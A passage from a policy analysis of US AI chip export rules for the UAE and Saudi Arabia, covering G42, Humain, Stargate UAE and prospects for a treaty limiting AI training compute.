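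Nvidia seems to have gone further than the rule demanded, at least for now, since the rule requires a licence rather than imposing a ban. Its caution is understandable, because investigators have been looking at whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company and Nvidia partner, diverted chips to China. Sellers of Nvidia chips have also begun to warn "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware, against supplying Chinese customers, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026).

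The halt is impressive evidence of how quickly a compute regime could work. Within about ten days of one government publishing a rule, one company had stopped supplying four countries with a combined population of nearly 400 million, which is faster than any treaty body could act. Singapore's case is less encouraging for other governments, because it was among the first to sign the Pax Silica declaration and less than a year later was on a list of countries with a high risk of diversion. The Emirates and India will have noticed that membership did not protect it.

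### What a negotiated regime could take over

Any of the plans would need to start with a record of where the chips are, and US export rules already produce part of one. Licence applications identify buyers, exporters must report exempt shipments to the five countries, and data centres must check who owns their customers. The record will be least complete for countries like India, where most buyers need no licence. China would also have little reason to accept an American record as the starting point for inspections.

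A training limit would also require a different legal test, because it depends on what the customer is running, and BIS decides mainly by who owns the customer.

In this respect, the November rule was further from a training limit than the Diffusion Rule had been. When BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, it also removed the controls on model weights, which were one of the few parts of export law that dealt with how powerful a model was.

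The exemption for recommender systems comes closest to regulating how chips are used. To apply it, data centre operators have to know whether a Chinese tenant is ranking videos or training a language model, since the same chips can do both. If operators find a reliable way to tell, inspectors under a treaty could use it too, but if they just take the tenant's word, the exemption could become another loophole.

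A third state also has to consider how long American terms will last, because some changes have gone in opposite directions under the same president. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal for certain sales to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100, among the eligible chips. Sellers must certify that American customers have enough supply, submit the chips to independent testing in the United States and check who will use them remotely. Ten months later, BIS restricted the computing power that Chinese companies could rent in other countries. A Gulf company might turn away a Chinese customer to protect its own licences, and then see the United States approve a sale of similar chips directly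 to China.

It has also become hard to predict who writes the rules. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency. The rule is interim and open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so its terms may change again.

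A government deciding whether to give up some of its computing power would want a firmer promise of chip supply than this. A treaty could in principle provide one, because a new president could not cancel it as easily as BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule. But MIRI's draft would give members only a presumption that chip sales will go ahead, and the United States and China could amend even that on their own.

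## The security terms on chips for the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has the most AI hardware of the four states and the most detailed arrangement with Washington for getting more. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls its main AI company, G42. US decisions about what G42 may buy therefore also determine how much computing power the Emirati state can influence.

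The arrangement has grown in stages since 2023. The Emirates distanced themselves from China and promised money, and the United States allowed more chip exports to them. Most of the resulting terms are meant to keep the chips away from China, and almost none limit what G42 or its customers may train.

### From Chinese suppliers to an American campus

The US licence requirement for advanced chips going to the Middle East took effect in November 2023. G42 cut its business ties with Chinese companies the same month, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). American lawmakers had been questioning G42's Chinese investments, and no Chinese supplier could have replaced Nvidia.

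In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations, and the two companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The Biden administration also granted G42 licences to buy Nvidia chips. Microsoft's seat on the board gave Washington an extra safeguard, because Microsoft had its own reasons to make sure G42 kept its promises.

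When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. It centres on a campus with 5 gigawatts of data centres, the largest such project outside the United States according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42 is building the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, for OpenAI, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners.

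In return for the chips, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The Emirati ambassador to Washington called the two sets of projects "dual investments" in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025).

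G42 still had to wait for its chips. In October 2025 the United States approved chip sales to the Emirates only for American companies such as Oracle, after the Emirates had agreed to invest an undisclosed amount in the United States. G42 told Semafor that its safeguards already exceeded the licence conditions, which left it with few improvements to offer. One risk analyst attributed the delay to "bandwidth issues" in the administration, the kind of overload Carnegie had warned about.

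A month later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not describe. It said BIS was engaging with the companies about these requirements, so some details may still have been open when it announced the approvals.

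### The July 2026 rule

BIS replaced much of this case-by-case licensing with a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published the rule as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

American export law sorts countries into lettered groups, which determine what exporters can send them without a licence. The Emirates had been in two groups for countries where BIS worries about the spread of missiles and of chemical and biological weapons. The rule moved the Emirates from both into group A:5, which also includes Japan, most NATO members and India.

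That move alone would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, because BIS was enforcing it only for countries in the less trusted groups. BIS therefore wrote an exception to keep the requirement for the Emirates. The law firm Covington explains that BIS relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had stopped enforcing elsewhere but had not yet repealed.

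It then exempted a list of approved recipients. The list also determines who can use Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception for many other sensitive goods, including some military equipment.

| Recipient in the Emirates | AI chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
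| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | No, but BIS intends to review its applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones and government contractors | No, but they can apply to join the list | No, but they can apply | Not applicable |

The differences between the rows can look odd. For example, Amazon can use the exception to import thermal cameras to guard its data centres, but G42 can't, even though it can import the far more valuable chips used in data centres.

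The rule sets no limit on how many chips a listed recipient can buy. In November 2025 G42 had permission for 35,000 GB300s, but since July it has been able to order as many as it can pay for and Nvidia will sell.

Government agencies have the most generous terms of any Emirati buyer, with no limit on quantity and no expiry date. An Emirati ministry could build its own large cluster, which would come closer to sovereign compute than anything G42 builds with American partners. The ministry would still depend on the United States for replacement chips, and BIS could take the agencies off the list. But a government that expected a ban could stockpile chips first, which is what Barnett worries about.

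BIS's July rule sets no security conditions, such as guards, audits or regular reports, when a listed recipient buys chips. A licence can require these, and the November 2025 approvals did require security measures and reporting. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year, so it will also lose a source of information about who is buying what. The two governments may have privately agreed on conditions that do not appear in the rule.

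Some older restrictions still apply, including the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers. An exporter also needs a licence if it knows the chips will train models for a Chinese company for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The final owner and every end user of a licence-free chip must be on the list, so G42 cannot resell these chips to an unlisted company.

Renting was harder to police because in July BIS did not yet treat rented computing power as an export, so a customer who only rented a chip probably did not count as its end user. In *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, published in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, Mattone (2026) reported critics' fear that the capacity could be rented to Beijing. That objection was sound at the time, but the November rule on remote access has since addressed much of it.

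### What it would mean for G42 to become American

The approval of G42 and Core42 lasts for 270 days. Lawyers have disagreed about when it ends. The Federal Register gives 6 April 2027, both in BIS's explanation of the rule and in the regulation itself. That is 270 days after 10 July 2026.

*BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, puts the expiry 270 days *after* 6 April 2027. Taken literally, that means 1 January 2028, but the same sentence also counts the 270 days from July, so this is probably a slip. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a note by Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden, gives 10 April. Both dates are wrong, and an exporter who relied on either could ship chips after the approval had ended.

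BIS's explanation and the regulation differ on the condition for keeping the approval. In the explanation, BIS says that the two companies will have to apply for a new approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline. The regulation does not include this condition and ends the approval on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Under that wording, G42 could reorganise itself as an American company and still lose the approval if BIS gave no notice, or BIS could extend the approval without any change at G42.

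BIS also does not define what counts as a US company, as Morgan Lewis points out. It could mean a company that has registered in the United States, moved its headquarters there or sold most of its shares to Americans. If G42 only registered in Delaware, Sheikh Tahnoon could keep control, and little would change in Abu Dhabi. If he sold most of it to American investors, the Emirates would lose their own leading AI company and mainly host foreign ones.

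Becoming American would also defeat one of the original purposes of G42's security system. According to Semafor, the company began developing it in response to the Cloud Act, a 2018 law that lets American investigators obtain customer data from American technology companies even when the data is abroad. The Emirates saw the law as a threat to their control over their own data, and an American G42 would presumably have to obey it.

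Limits on computing power would be easier to extend to the Emirates if G42 were an American company. If Congress capped the size of training runs by American companies, the cap could then cover G42's clusters in Abu Dhabi without a separate treaty with the Emirates. It would not cover clusters owned by the Emirati government.

Missing the deadline would not necessarily do G42 serious harm. Any company in the Emirates can apply for the list under the rule, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The rule does not require G42 to return chips it has already received. The deadline mainly gives Washington a regular opportunity to ask for more.

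### Security inside G42's data centres

G42 holds its American chips in data centres covered by a set of security measures it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. Most of the public information about these measures comes from G42, which has an interest in describing them favourably.

G42 built the data centres using only hardware from Western countries, to avoid hidden Chinese access. It keeps the servers on separate systems from the cameras and cooling equipment, so that an intruder who hacks that equipment can't use it to reach the chips. The servers use an encryption standard that the US military accepts. G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not allow Chinese nationals to work at the sites.

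It also monitors activity inside the buildings in real time. Semafor reports that this includes changes in computing load that might suggest a customer is building a model large enough to raise national security concerns. The principle is plausible, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while a service that answers users' questions has a load that rises and falls over the day. G42 has not published the size of run that would trigger an alarm, or said whether it would then have to stop the customer or tell anyone.

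In February 2026 G42 announced that it also intends to verify the location of its chips continuously and to use cryptography to track how much computing its clusters do. Together these measures would give officials a "common operating picture" of where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

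It is unclear how much of this exists. The February announcement was of an intention to build a common operating picture, but three months earlier a G42 press release distributed by Medianet (2025) had described the chip licences as building on one that the two countries had already developed. At a meeting of the two governments' working group on AI, the American side praised the Regulated Technology Environment as operational, but G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, according to UAE Preferred's *US UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*.

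The working group also mentioned "jointly agreed security and governance requirements". Neither government has published them, and the conditions on the November 2025 licences are secret too. The public therefore doesn't know:

- what G42 must report to BIS, and how often
- whether American officials can inspect a site without warning, or see the monitoring data directly
- what would happen to the chips already in place if G42 broke the terms
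- whether the conditions on licensed chips also cover the ones that G42 buys without a licence.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of alarms would help people avoid them. But secrecy also means that outsiders have to trust G42 and BIS when they say the safeguards work, and that a government considering similar terms could not read the UAE's terms first.

### What the terms would do for a compute regime

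The next table shows whether each of the main terms prevents diversion, limits training or allows anyone except the United States to inspect. The last column does not count inspection by the Emirates, whose government helped to design the Regulated Technology Environment.

| Term | Prevents diversion | Limits training | Allows others to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved recipients | Yes, for the hardware | No | No |
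| Licences for Chinese-owned buyers and large Chinese tenants | Yes | Only for those customers | No |
| Locked sites, screening and Western-only hardware | Yes | No | No |
| Monitoring of computing load | Partly | It might detect a large run, but there is no public limit | No public provision |
| Location checks and tracking of use (planned) | Yes, if they work | They could measure a run, but there is no public limit | For "relevant regulatory authorities", which G42 does not name |
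| G42 becoming American | Indirectly | Only if US law later sets a limit | No |

The terms look fairly strong against diversion. Smuggling thousands of servers out of a guarded building that American companies help to operate would be difficult, and the location checks would make it harder. They are weaker on rental, because G42 has to find out who really owns each customer.

The published terms place almost no limits on what approved customers may train. The closest thing to a limit is a voluntary policy from G42, which signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The company then published a framework that sets out when a model's abilities, for instance in biology or hacking, require tighter security (G42, 2025). In it, G42 also promises independent audits. The framework applies to what a model can do rather than how much computing power was used to train it.

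Even so, the planned tracking could be useful to a treaty. Suppose the records showed that one customer used 10,000 GB300s for twelve hours. At 50 percent utilization, that is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the limit in MIRI's draft. At full utilization, it would be slightly above the limit. An inspector who trusted the records could do this calculation for every customer without seeing any code or data, but someone would still have to detect a developer who split one run among several accounts.

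MIRI's draft and Plan A both rely on Chinese and American inspectors, but G42 won't let Chinese nationals work in its data centres and has spent three years persuading Washington that China can't get in. If the United States and China agreed on a training limit, the Emirates would have to reverse one of the main promises they made to get the chips. They would need American approval, because Washington could otherwise treat a Chinese inspection as a breach.

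G42 wants its framework to become a model for other countries in Pax Silica. If it did, the same monitoring equipment would be running in many countries by the time a treaty came into force, which would save the inspectors years of work. But China would have had no part in designing the equipment and would have good reason to suspect that the United States could alter the records.

### The Iran war, investment and cryptocurrency

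BIS gave several reasons for the July rule that have little to do with how well G42 guards its chips. It praised the Emirates for their "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It also called them the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and a source of more than $1 trillion in investment. That figure probably includes promised investment, since the Emirates pledged in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years.

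Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, connects the decision to the Emirates' growing role in American strategy towards Iran. The Jerusalem Post makes the connection more directly in its headline, *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*. The timing supports this view, because the rule came about five months after the strikes began, while the Emirates had been arguing for their safeguards since 2023.

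Critics suspect that the Trump family's business interests were another motive. MGX, the company whose applications BIS intends to review favourably, bought a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It paid with USD1, a digital token meant to hold the value of one dollar, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). World Liberty Financial, a company with ties to Trump's family, issues USD1. Issuers of such tokens can earn interest on the dollars they hold in reserve, so a $2 billion purchase is valuable to them. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed, four days before Trump's inauguration, to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million.

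Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, criticized the July rule and called on Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to testify about it and its risks to national security. No public evidence shows that the payments led to the rule, and the war alone gave the administration sufficient reason for it. But it is reasonable to suspect that the payments played a part, because they went to a business linked to the president's family while his administration was deciding on the chips. The secrecy of the security terms makes that suspicion harder to dispel.

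Supporters reply that the arrangement makes American technology safer abroad. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls it a "gold standard" for giving allies access to American technology while preventing diversion. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, the head of Core42, rejected some of the commentary on the rule as inaccurate. BIS also addresses the concern that chips for Abu Dhabi leave fewer for American sites, saying the exports will not compromise the building of data centres in the United States.

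There is a good case that selling chips to a large, guarded campus with American tenants is safer than selling them to many small buyers in countries with weaker controls. That supports granting licences with strict conditions, but it gives less support to a rule that drops the licence requirement for the armed forces and sets no public conditions. The rest of the justification comes from the favours BIS lists. Saudi Arabia or India would find such a bargain hard to copy, because neither can know in advance what help in a war, or how much investment, would be enough for a place on the list.

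The bargain also affects whether the Emirates would join a training limit. They gave up Chinese technology and promised enormous sums in exchange for chips they expected to use freely. They would probably demand compensation if Washington later agreed with Beijing to restrict that use. But their legal protection is weak, because BIS wrote the list without public comment and could shorten it the same way.

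### How much of the campus is running

According to the public record, no AI chips were running at the campus in mid-November 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, last updated on 18 November, lists current capacity as zero. Epoch expected the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts, to be operational at the start of December.

That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch's latest satellite image of the site is a year old. The image showed two partly finished buildings and no clear sign of work on others. Epoch estimated the opening date by comparing the two buildings with a similar data centre in Ajman, another of the seven emirates, which was more than a year late. Some of the chips could have been running by November without appearing in these data.

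The builders' forecasts have slipped slightly. In December 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reported that work was going "full steam ahead". By June the forecast was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that in late October G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026 but had given no date.

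The table gives Epoch's projections for Stargate UAE and how long training runs of two sizes would take at each stage if one developer used all the chips at 50 percent utilization.

| Stage | Epoch AI's projected date | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 megawatts | December 2026 | 253,000 | 2.2 hours | 9 days |
| Full gigawatt | January 2028 | 2,021,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

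The first stage would hold about 100,000 GB300s, nearly three times as many as G42's licence of November 2025 allowed. According to Epoch AI, reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire about that many of the best Nvidia chips each year. At the same ratio of chips to power, the whole 5-gigawatt project would hold the equivalent of about 10 million H100s. That is half of the 20 million in the TRG ranking, though later chips may do more computing with the same power.

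Most of the chips for the full gigawatt would probably arrive after G42's approval lapses in April 2027. OpenAI and Oracle have no such deadline, so they could buy chips for the site even if G42 could not. The deadline may therefore affect who owns the hardware more than how much of it the Emirates host.

After Iranian attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Emirati authorities began to revise the original plan for a single campus of 10 square miles, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. The first gigawatt will probably stay at the original site, with more protection from drones and missiles. The other four gigawatts will probably be spread across the country, with some buildings underground. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

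A dispersed network would be safer from drones but harder to inspect. Analysts such as Epoch's can use satellite images to follow construction in open desert, but they would learn much less about underground data halls. Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive systems, including military ones, inside mountains. The armed forces can already buy chips without a licence, and the Emirates would probably be least willing to admit foreign inspectors to a military site inside a mountain.

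## Saudi Arabia's chip licences and the Gulf's bargaining power

Saudi Arabia has made much the same deal with Washington as the Emirates, but it started later and has received less. Its main AI company, Humain, launched in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, holds 51 percent of the company and the state oil company Aramco holds 49, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The Saudi government can therefore direct how Humain's hardware is used, subject to the conditions attached to it.

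### What Humain has announced and what it has switched on

In November 2025 Humain said it would deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. The plan includes sites in the United States (Middle East AI News, *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*), so Saudi Arabia itself would hold fewer. Fortune (2025) reported that Humain also announced a project with Amazon to put 150,000 chips in Riyadh, and a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's company xAI as its first customer. xAI would use the data centre partly to train future versions of its Grok models.

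The licence Humain received that month, alongside G42's, covered the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips. The Middle East Institute calls this modest, since a gigawatt of data centres holds roughly 500,000 such chips. At that ratio, the licensed chips would fill about 70 megawatts of data centres, or a seventh of the xAI site.

The first shipment of Nvidia chips arrived in December 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). Two months later Humain was installing 1,024 accelerators from Qualcomm, another American company, to run models rather than train them (Ismail, *HUMAIN begins installing Qualcomm AI racks at data center*, 2026). By September 2026 it had opened a cloud service on Nvidia's B300, the processor used in the GB300. According to Middle East AI News, Humain said that customers were using over 90 percent of the cluster and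 that it would expand to about 35 megawatts by mid-2027.

In October Humain announced a further 84 megawatts with Nvidia. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) divides this into 14 megawatts of B300s, starting in the last quarter of 2026, and 70 megawatts of the newer Vera Rubin chips in mid-2027. An unnamed American customer would take 50 of those 70 megawatts, leaving 20 for Humain's cloud. If the first 14 are also for the cloud, its total would be 34, almost the 35 that Humain had promised in September, which suggests the cluster already running was very small.

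The bigger sites are further off. In August 2025 Humain expected to open data centres of up to 100 megawatts each in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Humain was still inviting bids to build a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh, though this may be a different building from the one it expected to open there earlier that year. The xAI site was still a plan in September.

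Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt AI campus at Neom, the new city on the Red Sea coast. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts there, and the site should start operating in late 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

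The next table shows what these amounts of hardware could do if one developer used all of it for training at 50 percent utilization. It counts each chip as 2.5 H100-equivalents and uses the Middle East Institute's ratio for the xAI site.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase of the October 2026 plan (about 6,000 B300s) | 15,000 | 37 hours | 5 months |
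| Licence of November 2025 (35,000 GB300s) | 87,500 | 6.4 hours | 27 days |
| xAI site, if built (about 250,000 GB300s) | 625,000 | 54 minutes | 3.7 days |
| Humain's full plan, including American sites (600,000 GB300s) | 1.5 million | 22 minutes | 37 hours |

Saudi Arabia is therefore close to having enough chips to exceed the limit in MIRI's draft by running them for under two days, but it is years away from having the hardware it has announced. The delay is useful to anyone hoping to bring the kingdom into a regime that limits computing power, because the United States still controls most of the chips Saudi Arabia wants.

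### What Riyadh promised in return

Trump and the crown prince announced an AI memorandum on 18 November 2025, and the two countries' foreign ministers signed a "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership" the next day. Very little is public about either. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) describes the memorandum in one sentence, as giving the kingdom access to American systems while protecting US technology from foreign influence. The White House had no further details when reporters asked, according to Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025). The partnership covers chip supply, data centres, applications and investment, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025).

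The most concrete term comes from unnamed people who told Bloomberg before the signing that Washington would look favourably on licence applications for a negotiated volume of chips (The Japan Times, 2025). This is weaker than a promise to supply them. Ten months later, neither government had said how many chips the kingdom could buy, according to *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026).

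Saudi Arabia raised its promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The crown prince said the kingdom would spend $50 billion on chips in the short term.

The pledges about China come mostly from companies. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, guaranteed American officials that the company would not buy Huawei equipment, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). DataVolt's chief executive told Martin that it would use no Chinese components, technology or suppliers. Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that Humain also agreed, as part of the deal for its licences, not to let anyone train Chinese frontier models on its chips.

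That last promise is unusual because it restricts what a data centre may train. But the restriction depends on the developer's nationality and doesn't limit the model's size. xAI could train the largest model the hardware allowed, while a Chinese company would break the terms by training a much smaller one.

The licences may carry other conditions. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Chavez (2025) expected Saudi licences to ban Chinese technology and staff and to require activity logs, audits and American inspection rights. Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* reported that the two governments had discussed American oversight of the chips inside Saudi buildings and would confine them to pre-approved uses. If limits on use can exclude certain kinds of customer, they could in principle also exclude training runs above a certain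 size.

The promises do not stop Chinese companies from expanding elsewhere in the kingdom. At a technology conference in Riyadh in September 2026, Tencent's cloud business announced a licence to serve Saudi government and financial clients. Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that ByteDance's cloud arm is setting up its first physical infrastructure in the Middle East with the Saudi telecoms company Mobily. Humain itself has commissioned an Arabic-language model from the Chinese company MiniMax and plans to offer Chinese open models on its own servers.

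### Why the Emirates got better terms

Saudi Arabia has not received a status comparable to the one the Emirates gained in July 2026. Neither has any other state in the Middle East, including Israel, as Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) noted at the time. The table compares the Saudi and Emirati positions in late 2026.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
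|---|---|---|
| Licence for advanced AI chips | Not needed by the government, G42 or eight American companies | Still needed |
| Promised investment in the US | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Almost $1 trillion |
| Chinese technology | G42 cut its ties from 2023 | Humain avoids Huawei, but Chinese cloud companies are expanding |
| Operation of the main AI sites | American companies help to operate the Abu Dhabi campus | Humain expected to operate its own Nvidia clusters; Amazon to run its AI Zone |

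BIS has explained why it upgraded the Emirates, but not why it left out Saudi Arabia. According to Baker McKenzie, its reasons for the upgrade included the war with Iran, commercial ties, the Emirates' status as a Major Defense Partner and their commitment to effective export controls. Neither investment nor defence cooperation in general is likely to explain the difference. The Saudi investment pledge is nearly as large as the Emirati one, and Trump signed a Strategic Defense Agreement with the Saudi crown prince in November 2025 and approved future sales of F-35 fighters.

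Help in the war and stricter controls on technology are more likely explanations. The Emirates were several years ahead on controls. Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 set up a joint compliance committee, with financial penalties and arbitration in London if either side broke its terms. Chavez found no public equivalent for Humain's projects with Nvidia and Amazon in October 2025. He also expected Humain to own and operate its entire Nvidia system, which would bring Saudi Arabia closer to sovereign compute than G42's campus brings the Emirates. That independence gives Washington a good reason to keep approving Saudi purchases one at a time.

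### Money, power and the Chinese alternative

American AI companies need money and electricity, and the Gulf states can offer both. Greg Allen of CSIS told Axios in *Why the Middle East is a hub for AI investment* (2025) that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates hope to win data centres with their "deep pockets" and their ability to build new electricity supplies quickly. Permits are also easier to get where the landowner, the utility and the investor all answer to the same government.

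The evidence that Saudi Arabia can build quickly is mixed. DataVolt's chief executive says that finishing the first 100 megawatts at Neom in 13 months would be a world record for such a facility, but Finke's fastest example of a frontier data centre took about four months. Electricity may be a bottleneck as well as an attraction. In November 2026 a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Of this, $373 million pays for substations and power lines for a future gigawatt, and $293 million buys chips for only 25 megawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Those 25 megawatts are less than 1 percent of the 3 gigawatts that Humain wants by 2030. Nexithon argues that the kingdom lacks power connections that arrive on time.

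Cheap power is a weaker attraction than it sounds, since Lokshin found little difference in costs between countries. American companies mainly gain outside capital and a site that is available soon. Both would be less valuable if a treaty slowed the race between those companies.

The threat to buy from China instead is weak too. Both states rely on telecoms networks that Huawei and other Chinese firms built, and Huawei planned to invest $400 million in its Saudi cloud region by 2028, according to TrendForce. But Huawei can't supply AI chips on the scale the Gulf wants. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even on the very generous assumption that Nvidia made 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026, as many as existed worldwide that May, Huawei would make fewer than 800,000. That is about half of what Humain's full plan requires, and Chinese companies want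 those chips themselves.

Buying Huawei's AI chips would also endanger a Gulf company's American licences. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, Fortune (2025) reported. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Humain, Tareq Amin, US chip vendors, Deutsche Telekom* describes the accompanying guidance more mildly, as a warning about the risks. Either version would deter a company waiting for 600,000 Nvidia chips.

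A small Chinese sale is more plausible. James Kynge of Chatham House told Semafor that the Gulf is where China can show the world that its technology is often a better buy than America's, so Beijing might accept a loss on a prestigious order. A few thousand Ascend chips would be almost useless for matching the frontier, but they could break a training limit of 10^24 FLOP within weeks. This is a problem if China has not joined the limit, because joining would commit it to controlling such sales.

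### Dependence on Nvidia and exposure to war

The Gulf's reliance on Nvidia became more obvious in November 2026, when Jensen Huang stepped down as the company's chief executive after a personal scandal. Huang had his own relationships with Gulf leaders and had promoted "sovereign AI", the idea that every country should have its own AI systems. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, asked two specialists what his departure would change. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thought the deals would survive because they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but pay more attention to compliance and how customers use the chips.

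Hancock writes that the Gulf's more immediate concern is Washington's response. The upheaval has helped lawmakers who want to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence law. Buying from more companies would not protect the Gulf from such controls. Humain also uses hardware from AMD and Qualcomm, but both are American, and their most advanced AI chips need the same kind of licence.

Since Iran attacked Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026, data centres in the region have also depended on American air defence to stay in business. The attacks did not stop the region's building programme.

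Saudi Arabia can reduce the danger of attack by building data centres farther from Iran. Dammam lies on the Gulf coast opposite Iran, while Neom is on the far side of the kingdom. But DataVolt intends to sell all 1.5 gigawatts of Neom's planned computing capacity to customers abroad, who would reach it over undersea cables that an attacker could cut.

### Whether the Gulf would accept a limit on training

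The argument that the Gulf states would be easy to bring into a plan to limit AI computing power is based on their dependence on the United States. They can't make AI chips or buy enough of them from China, and they need American protection for their data centres.

Saudi Arabia should be especially easy to constrain while its chips are still on order. Humain has already accepted a licence that forbids some training. Washington could add a size limit to the next licence without waiting for a treaty, and check compliance through the logs and inspections that Chavez expected. In the Emirates, where approved buyers no longer need licences, BIS would first have to change the July rule.

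The leverage created by the Gulf states' dependence on imported chips also has limits. An embargo would block new chips but leave existing ones running, so it would hurt Saudi Arabia today more than it would hurt the Emirates after the first stage of Stargate UAE opens. Using an embargo to enforce a cap would also hurt the American companies that rent or own much of the capacity, giving them reasons of their own to lobby for exemptions.

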